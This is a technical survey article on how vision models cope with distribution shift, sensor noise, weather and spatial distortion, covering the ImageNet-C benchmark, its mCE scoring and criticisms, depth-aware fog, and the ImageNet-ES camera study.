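# Robustness of deployed vision models to distribution shift, noise and spatial distortion

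## What a deployed vision model must tolerate, and how tolerance is measured

In computer vision, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when images differ from those it was trained on. The difference may be small, such as a camera tilted a few degrees, or large, such as a snowstorm at night for driving software trained on daylight images. Vision models are now used in cars, clinics, factories and phones. Developers usually test them first on images that closely resemble the training images, but a good score on those does not show how well the models will handle other images. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built test sets to measure this.

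A vision model that works well in clear daylight can do much worse in bad weather or at night. HRNet is a neural network that sorts every pixel of a street photograph into one of 19 classes, such as road, person or traffic light. One version was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes taken mostly in German cities, by day and in good weather. It scores 80.4 out of 100 on Cityscapes' own test images. The score is mean intersection over union: for each class, the number of pixels that the model and the human annotators both assign to it, divided by the number that either assigns to it, averaged over the classes. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) ran the same trained network on photographs they had taken in bad conditions on Swiss roads. It scored 44.8 in rain, 38.4 in fog, 35.1 in snow and 20.6 at night.

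The weather did not cause all of that loss, since the country and the camera changed as well. The network had enough capacity to handle bad weather, but its original training images included no roads in fog. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained it on both collections together, it scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on the bad-weather pictures.

### Models and scores

Most robustness research uses image classification, a simpler task than interpreting road scenes. The model receives a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. The standard collection is ImageNet, whose usual version has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, plus 50,000 for testing. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's highest-ranked label is correct, and clean accuracy is top-1 accuracy on unaltered test images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions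 and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports a clean accuracy of 76.1% for ResNet-50, a network used in nearly every study of the subject. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best models had come close to 91% by late 2024.

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a texture, and later layers combine these responses to detect larger shapes. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and compares every patch with every other, so distant parts of the image can influence each other from the first layer.

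CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, differs in its training more than in its architecture. It consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on 400 million captioned pictures from the web to place each picture close to its caption in a shared numerical space. To classify a photograph, the user writes the candidate labels as phrases, and CLIP picks the phrase closest to the picture.

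Models trained on that scale have narrowed the gap that HRNet showed. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes a road-scene system that learns its classes from Cityscapes alone but builds on two frozen networks, CLIP and DINOv2. DINOv2 was pretrained on a large set of unlabeled images. The system scores 83.7 in fog, 75.3 in snow and 74.2 in rain, but only 57.9 at night. Part of the gain may come from the pretraining images, which very likely already included fog and snow.

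### What changes between training and use

Besides the more obvious changes in weather and light, a road-scene model must handle changes that come from the camera. Hendrycks and Dietterich give physical causes for the degradations they simulate. Random noise appears in low light, motion blur when the camera moves fast, frost when ice forms on a lens or window, and blocky artefacts when software compresses the picture to save space. A degradation like these, which nobody chose to fool a particular model, is called a corruption.

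Other changes leave the picture sharp but move its contents. The road may tilt because the camera does, a pedestrian may stand at the edge of the frame instead of the middle, or a truck may appear from an angle missing from the training set. These spatial distortions also include scaling, stretching and the bending that a wide lens introduces. Style can change too, as with a child painted on the back of a bus or the figure drawn on a warning sign. Finally, a model may be moved to a country with different road markings or to a car with a different camera.

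Equipment deserves more attention than it usually gets. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes of poor camera images in cars into five groups, only one of which is the environment. The other four are variation in manufacture, ageing, wear and dirt from use, and interaction with the rest of the vehicle, such as the curve of the windscreen.

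Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, measured how much the camera alone can affect accuracy. They displayed ImageNet pictures from 200 categories on a screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with two ceiling lamps on or off, varying sensor sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original pictures correctly. Its accuracy averaged 50.2% across all the manual settings and reached 80.1% with the best of them, but fell to 32.2% on automatic exposure. The largest DINOv2 model lost much less on automatic exposure, falling from 94.7% to 84.3%.

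Baek and colleagues concede that photographing a dog on a screen is not the same as photographing a dog, and a bright screen in a dark room may be unusually hard for automatic exposure. The more useful finding is probably that tolerance of one kind of change is poor evidence of tolerance of another. Training ResNet-50 on heavily altered digital images raised its accuracy on simulated corruptions from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered its accuracy on the real photographs from 50.4% to 49.1%.

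### Distribution shift and its relatives

A collection of labelled images is a sample from a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$, where $X$ is an image and $Y$ is its correct label. This distribution factors into $P(X)$, how often each kind of image occurs, and $P(Y\mid X)$, which label is correct for a given image. Distribution shift means that $P(X,Y)$ in use differs from $P(X,Y)$ in training. In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. For example, foggy pictures may become more common, but the correct label for a foggy picture of a bus is still "bus".

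When label frequencies shift, by contrast, $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X\mid Y)$, the appearance of each class, stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example that a cough may become more likely to mean flu even though the symptoms of flu haven't changed. Similarly, a road-scene model moved to a city with more cyclists will process more images of bicycles, though the bicycles look the same as before. An ambiguous two-wheeled outline is then more likely to be a bicycle, so $P(Y\mid X)$ changes too.

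Unknown classes are a different problem. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a model trained on Cityscapes, which has no class for dogs. Any label the model can give the dog is wrong, so tolerance for blur won't help, and the model needs a way to decline to answer. The two problems can also occur together, as with a dog in fog, which is why *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats covariate shift and new categories as independent axes.

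Researchers use terms for distribution shift inconsistently. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses "semantic (label) shift" as though new classes and changed class frequencies were the same. Ferreira and colleagues use "semantic shift" only for known objects that look unfamiliar, such as an overturned truck. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. An engineer can correct for changed class frequencies by reweighting the model's outputs, but this doesn't help with a dirty lens.

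Images unlike a model's training data are commonly called "out-of-distribution", so the term is always relative to a particular training set. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that blur and noise were out-of-distribution for models trained on ImageNet but are common in images scraped from the web. The same blurry image can therefore be out-of-distribution for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but not for CLIP, which was trained on web images.

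Covariate shift also requires that the degraded image still has a correct label that someone could read from it, which may not be true in severe conditions. Some of the regions that Sakaridis and colleagues photographed were illegible even to people. Their annotators labelled those regions using a clear-weather picture of the same spot and the surrounding video, and marked them as unreadable in the image itself. A model that fails on such a region did not have the necessary information in its input. The failure may be just as dangerous for a car, but it calls for another sensor or a lower speed rather than better training.

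In their survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2025) say that vision models must be robust to distributional shifts, to "noisy and spatially distorted inputs", and to adversarial attacks (images altered on purpose to cause a mistake). Their example of a shift is a network trained on clean, sunny pictures that struggles in rain. Their examples of noise and distortion include sensor damage, rotation, scaling and changes of viewpoint.

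The first two requirements overlap heavily. Gupta and Passerone count weather and "image quality degradation" as distributional shifts, but they also count variation in the environment and damaged sensors as sources of noise. A rainy picture from a worn camera falls under both. This happens because distributional shift describes a relation between two sets of images, while noise describes what happened to a single image. It is clearer to treat corruptions and spatial distortions as ways of producing a covariate shift, provided the training set lacked them. The survey's criticism of the field holds under either classification. Most of the methods it compared for making networks more robust had been tested against only a narrow range of deliberate attacks and took too little account of natural variation.

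### Average case and worst case

Deliberate attacks differ from bad weather in how the alteration comes about, and that calls for a different measurement. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the two side by side. For a classifier $f$ and ordinary labelled images $(x,y)$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\,\big].$$

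Here $c$ is a corruption, drawn from a collection $C$ roughly as often as it occurs in the world. The formula gives average-case accuracy: corrupt many images at random, and count how often the model is still right. Adversarial robustness is

$$\min_{\delta\,:\,\|\delta\|_p<b} A(\delta),\qquad\text{with}\quad A(\delta)=\Pr\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

where $\delta$ is a pattern of small changes to the pixels, $A(\delta)$ is the model's accuracy when every image from $\mathcal{D}$ carries that pattern, $\|\delta\|_p$ is the pattern's size, and $b$ is a budget that keeps it small. The minimum replaces the average, so only the most harmful pattern counts.

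Taken literally, the second formula looks for one pattern to add to every image. Attackers and testers usually do something harsher and pick a fresh pattern for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big],$$

where the bracket $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Measured robustness to rotation depends on how the tester chooses the angle. Suppose a tester tries ten angles on every image, and the model fails on one angle per image, with the failures spread evenly over the ten. Accuracy averaged over all the angles is 90%. Accuracy is also 90% if the tester applies the worst single angle to every image. But if the tester can choose the worst angle for each image separately, accuracy is zero.

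All three numbers are correct, but they suit different situations. A hand-held phone tilts at random, so the average is the natural measure. A camera mounted crooked tilts every picture by the same amount, so the buyer wants to know the result at the worst single angle. Someone trying to get a forbidden image past a filter can try different versions until one succeeds, so the measure should use the worst version of each image.

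An average score depends on the mix of corruptions the tester chooses. ImageNet-C gives equal weight to its fifteen types of noise, blur, weather and compression, though few real cameras will meet them in equal parts. A worst-case score depends on how thoroughly the tester searches for harmful perturbations. Gupta and Passerone attacked ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, on ten ImageNet categories where its clean accuracy was 100%. A quick one-step attack lowered accuracy to 89.4%, and a multi-step attack with the same perturbation budget lowered it to 8.4%. The true worst case may be lower still, unless someone proves that no perturbation within the budget does more harm.

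### What a usable requirement contains

To judge whether a model is robust enough, an engineer needs a requirement as well as a robustness score. The requirement must specify a range of conditions, a minimum performance within that range, and what the system does outside it.

Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that the first two belong in one sentence. In their example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct position, under every condition on a list. They make the list by giving each cause of poor images a few states (a lens scratch is absent, low or high), combining the states, and removing the impossible combinations. This leaves 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations for the five groups of causes, or 252 in all.

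That number is manageable only because it counts combinations within each group, which leaves out cases such as a scratched lens at dusk. Combining all five groups freely would give about 80 million situations, and Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice among them to future work. Their scale also defines a "high" level of scratching as one that impairs object detection, so requiring a detector to work at that level would be contradictory. The range needs physical units, such as metres of visibility or degrees of tilt, that an inspector can check without running the model.

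The minimum performance can go wrong more quietly. Take an invented road-scene classifier with these results:

| Condition | Share of images | Accuracy | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 95% | 85.5 points |
| Rain | 8% | 80% | 6.4 points |
| Fog | 2% | 40% | 0.8 points |
| All | 100% | 92.7% | 92.7 points |

This model meets a requirement of "at least 90% accuracy", although it is wrong more often than right in fog. The average is also a poor guide to what to fix. Raising accuracy in fog from 40% to 80% would lift the average by 0.8 points, less than the 0.9 points gained by raising clear-weather accuracy from 95% to 96%.

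A model's average accuracy also does not carry over to places with a different mix of weather. In a valley with 60% clear images, 20% rain and 20% fog, the same model would average 81%, even though its accuracy in each kind of weather would be unchanged. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), which is about text rather than images, lists this as sub-population shift, where the same conditions occur in different proportions. Setting a separate minimum accuracy for each condition avoids the problem.

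Separate minimums need enough test images of each condition, and random collection does not supply them. Among 1,000 images drawn from the invented mix, about 20 would show fog. With so few images, a model whose true accuracy in fog is 40% could by chance score anywhere from roughly 20% to 60%. Real collections can contain even less fog. Sakaridis and colleagues found 23 foggy images among the 10,000 with pixel-level labels in BDD100K, a large driving dataset. Their own collection has 1,000 foggy images because they deliberately looked for fog.

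Accuracy tables don't show what the system does outside the range. Carmakers state the range as an operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated system is meant to work, and the car needs a way to detect when it has left those conditions. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents a pedestrian emergency-braking system, built for a simulator, that includes a detector for unfamiliar input as part of what its developers call a safety cage. The right response depends on the cause. Ferreira and colleagues suggest a backup sensor when the camera fails, but for an unknown object they advise against any plan that relies on getting a better answer. Yang and colleagues would have the car warn the driver and hand over control.

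Detecting when a prediction is unreliable is the hard step, and a model's own confidence is a weak guide. Sakaridis and colleagues tested networks on bad-weather road scenes, using a score that rewards low confidence where the image is unreadable. Three networks scored worse overall with their output probabilities as the measure of confidence than they would have with full confidence everywhere. Baek and colleagues compared five purpose-built detectors. ViM, one of the newest, was the best at flagging unknown classes but among the worst at flagging photographs that the classifier got wrong because of bad camera settings. An engineer who picks a detector for its record with unknown objects may therefore end up with one that misses badly exposed images.

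## ImageNet-C, the test of noise, blur, weather and compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by writing a program that damages photographs and running it over ImageNet's 50,000 test images. The program applies fifteen corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

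Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions, and the full set contains 3.75 million images with their original labels. Where possible, the corruptions vary randomly between images. For example, each image gets its own fog pattern.

The test is meant to measure how a model copes with damage that its developers did not prepare it for, so it restricts training. The first version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), prohibited training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 paper only discourages it and asks researchers to disclose it. Developers may train on any extra images and on other distortions, such as uniform noise. For tuning, they get four spare corruptions, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and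 altered colour saturation. The rule has little effect on models trained on web images, because those already include many blurred and noisy pictures.

### Sensor noise

A camera pixel measures light by counting photons, the particles of light. During the exposure it collects them and turns them into electric charge, which the electronics read out as a number. Randomness enters at several points in this process.

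Shot noise comes from the light itself. Photons arrive independently and at random moments, so a pixel that should collect $N$ of them on average will collect a few more in one exposure and a few fewer in the next. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Its standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{N}$, and the noise as a share of the signal is

$$\frac{\sqrt{N}}{N}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

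A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a standard deviation of 100 photons, or 1% noise, while one that collects 100 photons has a standard deviation of 10, or 10% noise. A room with a hundredth of the light therefore gives ten times the relative noise, even with a perfect sensor. Raising the camera's sensitivity setting (ISO) doesn't fix this, because it amplifies the signal and the noise together. A longer exposure collects more photons but risks motion blur. A wider lens opening also collects more, but leaves less of the scene in focus.

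The electronics add noise of their own, which does not depend on how bright the pixel is. It is the sum of many small disturbances, so it roughly follows the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. If this read noise has a standard deviation of $r$ photons' worth of charge, the total relative noise is $\sqrt{N+r^2}/N$, so Gaussian noise shows mainly in low light. With $r=5$, it makes no visible difference at 10,000 photons, but it raises the total from 10% to about 11% at 100 photons and from 20% to 28% at 25.

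Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute impulse noise to bit errors, which are faults in stored or transmitted data that replace a pixel's value with a completely wrong one. The picture then shows scattered black, white or brightly coloured dots, while the other pixels keep their correct values.

A copy of the program in YAMLE, a machine-learning software library, contains the recipe for each kind. With $x$ as the value of one colour channel of one pixel, from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), the first two are

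$$x_{\text{Gaussian}}=\text{clip}(x+\sigma z),\qquad x_{\text{shot}}=\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{Poisson}(cx)}{c}\right).$$

Here $z$ is a random draw from a standard Gaussian, $\text{Poisson}(cx)$ is a random count with mean $cx$, and "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. For impulse noise, the program picks a share $p$ of the values at random and sets each to 0 or 1.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
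|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise, $c$ | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse noise, $p$ | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |

The number $c$ is how many photons a fully bright value stands for. At severity 1, a white area represents 60 photons and has 13% noise. At severity 5, it represents three photons and has 58% noise, and each channel can take only four values (0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1). A dark grey of 0.1 then averages 0.3 photons and comes out black about three times in four. Impulse noise at severity 5 is similarly heavy. It changes 27% of the values, but because the program treats red, green and blue separately, about 61% of the pixels end up with at least one wrong channel.

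These settings add more noise than most cameras do. Software usually shrinks a photograph before a classifier receives it, and shrinking averages out noise. If each pixel of the small picture combines 100 sensor pixels, then 60 photons per pixel in the small picture means 0.6 photons per sensor pixel, so even severity 1 would correspond to near-darkness. The simulated levels are more realistic for a model that examines a small crop at full resolution, because less of the noise is averaged out.

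The simulated noise also differs in texture from real camera noise. As Baek and colleagues describe, a camera processes the sensor's signal before saving a picture, commonly with noise reduction, white balance and colour adjustment. This processing tends to make real noise blotchy, with neighbouring pixels affected together. ImageNet-C instead adds noise independently to every pixel value of a finished photograph.

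### Blur, weather and digital damage

The blur settings in ImageNet-C apply to images 224 pixels wide and high. Defocus blur replaces each pixel with an average over a disc whose radius is 3 pixels at severity 1 and 10 pixels at severity 5. Frosted glass blur softens the image, swaps pixels with others up to four pixels away, and softens it again. Motion blur smears the image along a line at a random angle. Zoom blur averages the image with enlarged copies of itself to imitate a camera moving quickly towards its subject. The largest copy is 10% bigger than the original at severity 1 and 30% bigger at severity 5.

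For snow, the program scatters random specks, enlarges them and smears them into streaks. It then whitens the photograph a little and lays the streaks over it twice, the second time upside down. For frost, it blends in a random piece of a photograph of ice crystals, which makes frost the only corruption that uses real pictures. YAMLE's copy lists six such photographs, but the code picks only from the first five. For fog, the program generates a cloudy texture with the diamond-square algorithm, a method for drawing artificial landscapes, adds it to the photograph and rescales the result. If the photograph's brightest value is 1, the original scene keeps 40% of its contrast at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5.

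The brightness corruption only makes pictures lighter, so ImageNet-C doesn't represent darkness except through the kind of noise that low light can cause. Yet night was by far the worst condition for the road-scene network that Sakaridis and colleagues tested.

Among the digital corruptions, contrast reduction pulls every value towards the picture's average, leaving 40% of the original contrast at severity 1 and 5% at severity 5. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels per channel, so at severity 5 the picture fits into about 13 of them. Pixelation shrinks the picture to between 60% and 25% of its width, then enlarges it again. JPEG compression uses quality settings from 25 down to 7, on a scale where 100 is best.

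The five severities of elastic stretching, one of the fifteen corruptions, do not form a single scale. Severities 1 and 2 warp the whole picture broadly, while severities 3 to 5 mostly make small areas ripple, so a model could do worse at severity 2 than at severity 3.

### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scale each by the errors of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning the standard method for ImageNet. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that model $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

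$$\text{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is its average over the fifteen corruptions:

$$\text{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}^f_c.$$

Researchers usually multiply both by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 by construction. Lower scores are better. A model can score above 100, as the compact network SqueezeNet did with 104.4.

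The table gives the published values for ResNet-50. The last column, its plain error rate, follows from multiplying the other two.

| Corruption | AlexNet's error rate | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | 71% |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 82 | 73% |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83 | 77% |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75 | 62% |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6% | 89 | 74% |
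| Motion blur | 78.6% | 78 | 61% |
| Zoom blur | 79.8% | 80 | 64% |
| Snow | 86.7% | 78 | 68% |
| Frost | 82.7% | 75 | 62% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66 | 54% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | 32% |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 71 | 61% |
| Elastic stretching | 64.6% | 85 | 55% |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 77 | 55% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77 | 47% |

The fifteen CE values average 76.9. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7, and the small difference is consistent with rounding each entry to a whole number. The plain error rates average about 61%, so a network that labels 76% of clean images correctly labels only about 39% of corrupted ones correctly.

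A low mCE may simply mean that a model is good at recognising objects in general. To separate that from robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each model's clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

Relative mCE is the average of these fifteen values. With Gaussian noise, for example, ResNet-50's error rises from 23.9% on clean images to about 70.9%, an increase of 47.0 points. AlexNet's rises from 43.5% to 88.6%, an increase of 45.1 points. ResNet-50 therefore has a CE of 80, which is better than AlexNet's, and a relative CE of 104, which is slightly worse.

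The same thing happens across the whole test. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE improved from 100 to 76.7 while the relative mCE worsened from 100 to 105.0. VGG-11, which came between the two, had a better mCE than AlexNet, at 93.5, but a much worse relative mCE, at 123.3. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they did better on all images, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

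That conclusion is probably too harsh, because it depends on counting losses in percentage points. AlexNet started with a clean accuracy of only 56.5%, and under impulse noise it was already wrong 92% of the time, so it had little left to lose. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, use a measure without this problem. Their attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong after the image changes. Where they cannot match clean and altered images one to one, they estimate it as

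$$\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $A$ is accuracy. Applied to the 2019 figures, this formula gives a loss of about 63% for AlexNet and 49% for ResNet-50. By that measure, robustness improved noticeably between the two.

### Scores from 2019 to 2026

In Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 comparison of networks trained only on clean ImageNet images, size and a richer internal structure helped more than any other design feature. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50 with parallel branches in each layer, had an mCE of 68.2, and the larger ResNeXt-101 had 62.2. ResNeXt-101's relative mCE was 80.1, so its error also rose less under corruption than AlexNet's did. DenseNet-121, whose layers each receive the outputs of many earlier ones, had a lower mCE than ResNet-50 (73.4 against 76.7) despite a slightly higher clean error (25.6% against 23.9%). Compact networks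 did worse, with an mCE of 80.8 for a CondenseNet and 84.6 for a smaller version of it.

Training on altered images later lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 53.6. Models with more training data reached lower values. OpenCodePapers' *domain generalization on imagenet c*, a collection of published results, lists mCE values of 38.7 for a vision transformer from 2021, 38.8 for the largest ConvNeXt from 2022, and 42.1 for another transformer from 2024. The ConvNeXt entry includes a warning that the alterations used in training overlap with the test's corruptions, the kind of disclosure Hendrycks and Dietterich asked for.

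The newest broad comparison is in *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces the successor to DINOv2. The researchers froze each network, trained a simple classifier on top with ordinary ImageNet images, and tested the result on ImageNet-C. DINOv3 scored 19.6, against 24.1 for DINOv2. Two networks trained on captioned pictures, PEcore and SigLIP 2, scored 22.7 and 30.0.

The results table marks these figures only as "lower is better". They are probably mCE, in which case DINOv3 gets roughly 15% of corrupted images wrong. If they are plain error rates, it gets 19.6% wrong. Both rates are far below ResNet-50's 61% and only about four to eight points above DINOv3's 11.6% error on clean images. Clean accuracy also no longer predicts how models rank on corrupted images, since SigLIP 2 has higher clean accuracy than DINOv2 (89.1% against 87.3%) but does worse on the corruptions.

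Other recent scores are harder to compare because researchers have moved away from mCE. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models in 2025, and the largest DINOv2 had the lowest overall attack success rate, at 10.3%. That figure averages six kinds of alteration, only one of which is ImageNet-C. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) reports plain accuracy on the fifteen corruptions, only at severity 5. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) also uses only severity 5, to save computation.

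Other tests now also use the name mCE. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about pictures, uses it for an average over 49 corruptions, relative to a reference model other than AlexNet. Qwen3-VL-30B had the best result on one set of questions, with 62.9. This score isn't comparable to ResNeXt-101's 62.2 from 2019, because only the name and the form of the calculation are the same.

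### Objections to the scoring

The choice of baseline can change how models rank on mCE, because dividing by AlexNet's error rates, which was intended to make corruptions comparable, also gives them different weights. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, but this isn't quite true for ranking models. AlexNet's error rate is 56.5% under the brightness corruption and 92.3% under impulse noise, so removing one point of error from brightness improves the mCE about 1.6 times as much as removing one point from impulse noise. Suppose one model's error rate is 10 points lower than another's under impulse noise but 7 points higher under brightness, and they tie on everything else. The first has the lower average error, but the second has the better mCE.

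Because the fifteen corruptions are weighted equally, the overall score can also hide a serious weakness on some of them. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares two copies of the Inception v3 network, one with ordinary training and one trained on images with added Gaussian noise. Noise training raised overall accuracy on the corruptions from 45.0% to 52.6%. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 67.5% under Gaussian noise, but fell from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% at low contrast.

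*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) takes a sensible approach, keeping the mCE formula but leaving the choice of baseline open and selecting corruptions to suit each field of use. Scores from different fields are then no longer comparable, which seems acceptable to someone who needs results for only one field.

A less obvious problem is that Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the finished images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the images with Gaussian noise also have slight compression damage. People can hardly see the difference, but it greatly affected the noise-trained Inception v3. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, the network labelled 57% of images correctly when researchers added the noise directly in memory, and only 10% when they used the stored files. In one example, its answer changed from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine".

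The measured benefit of noise training depends on which version of the images is used. Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network beat the ordinary one by 27 points in memory (67.5% against 40.3%) but by less than 4 points on the stored files (40.3% against 36.6%). The noise-trained network had apparently learned to handle one exact kind of noise, and slight compression changed that noise enough to remove most of the benefit. Compression may not explain every difference between the two versions, though. The ordinary network also lost 9 points under defocus blur, where mild compression should matter little. Image size may be another cause, because Inception v3 normally takes images larger than 224 pixels, and a blur of fixed width does less harm to a larger image.

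Hendrycks and Dietterich still recommend using the stored files so that everyone tests on identical images, according to their instructions as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats the stored and in-memory versions as separate tests, which is safer. Tests can differ even when the files are the same. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, used to resize the stored images and crop them again, although they were already the right size. Correcting this in May 2022 changed the ranking, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

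Severity 5, the only level used in the two 2026 studies of CLIP-style models, may be too severe to be informative. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing", and they report no human scores on these images that would show where recognition becomes impossible. If some severity 5 images are unrecognizable, models can't realistically score 100%, and nobody knows how high they could score.

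Small-scale versions of the test cannot replace it. Researchers often use CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to images 32 pixels wide, because it runs quickly, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found in 2018 that results on such small images do not predict robustness on larger ones.

### Fog with depth

The weather in ImageNet-C is flat. The program receives a photograph and a severity, with no information about how far away anything is, so it lays the same kind of fog over a nearby dog and a distant hill. Real fog thickens with distance. In the standard optical model, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera is

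$$t=e^{-\beta d},$$

where $d$ is the distance and $\beta$ measures the density of the fog. Take $\beta=0.03$ per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 100 metres. An object 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast, one at 50 metres keeps 22%, and one at 100 metres keeps 5%. A driver needs to know at what distance the model stops recognising a pedestrian, and a fog severity from 1 to 5 cannot answer that.

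Defocus has the same flaw. A real lens focuses at one distance and blurs what lies nearer or farther, whereas ImageNet-C blurs everything equally. 3D Common Corruptions, a set from the Swiss university EPFL, uses the estimated depth of each part of a photograph to place fog and blur more realistically. RobustBench added the ImageNet version, ImageNet-3DCC, in May 2022. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, it did so because the corruptions are more realistic and because existing models may have overfitted to ImageNet-C, meaning that developers had tuned them to its fifteen corruptions. RobustBench continued to sort its list by ImageNet-C scores. Depth-aware corruptions are still simulations, and an error in the estimated depth puts the fog in the wrong place.

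### Real cameras under controlled light

Baek and colleagues made ImageNet-ES by photographing pictures on a screen, with real rather than simulated changes in light and exposure. It has 202,000 photographs of 2,000 ImageNet pictures. In the test portion, the camera photographed each picture with the lamps on and off, using automatic exposure and 27 manual settings. The manual settings combine three sensitivities (ISO 250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter speeds (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second) and three lens openings (f/5, f/9 and f/16).

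A real camera changes several image properties at once, while ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time. Higher sensitivity brightens the picture and also amplifies its noise. A wider aperture brightens it and narrows the zone of sharp focus. However, when the camera photographs still images on a screen, a slow shutter causes overexposure without motion blur because nothing moves.

ImageNet-ES has a similar severity problem. Multiplying the three ranges shows that the brightest setting gives about 160,000 times the signal of the darkest, so some pictures will inevitably be almost black or almost white. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 labelled 79.0% of images correctly at its five best settings and 4.5% at its five worst. Its average of 50.2% over all the manual settings therefore depends heavily on how many very poor settings the test includes. The automatic-exposure results are a better guide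 to ordinary use, since most cameras set exposure automatically.

At its best setting, EfficientNet-B0, which has 5 million parameters, reached 83.8%, while a CLIP-type model with 632 million parameters reached 79.1% on automatic exposure. Baek and colleagues picked the best setting after seeing the test results, so a camera in use would gain less. Still, a buyer with a poor camera might do better to adjust the exposure than to pay for a bigger model. The right adjustment is hard to judge by eye, because some of the pictures the models handled best looked washed out to people.

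Training on real photographs improved accuracy on the simulated test only slightly. When Baek and colleagues replaced half of ResNet-50's fine-tuning images with photographs from their own studio, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 55.8% on ImageNet-ES and from 51.0% to 51.8% on ImageNet-C. The training and test photographs were taken in the same room with the same equipment, so part of the gain on ImageNet-ES may be specific to that studio.

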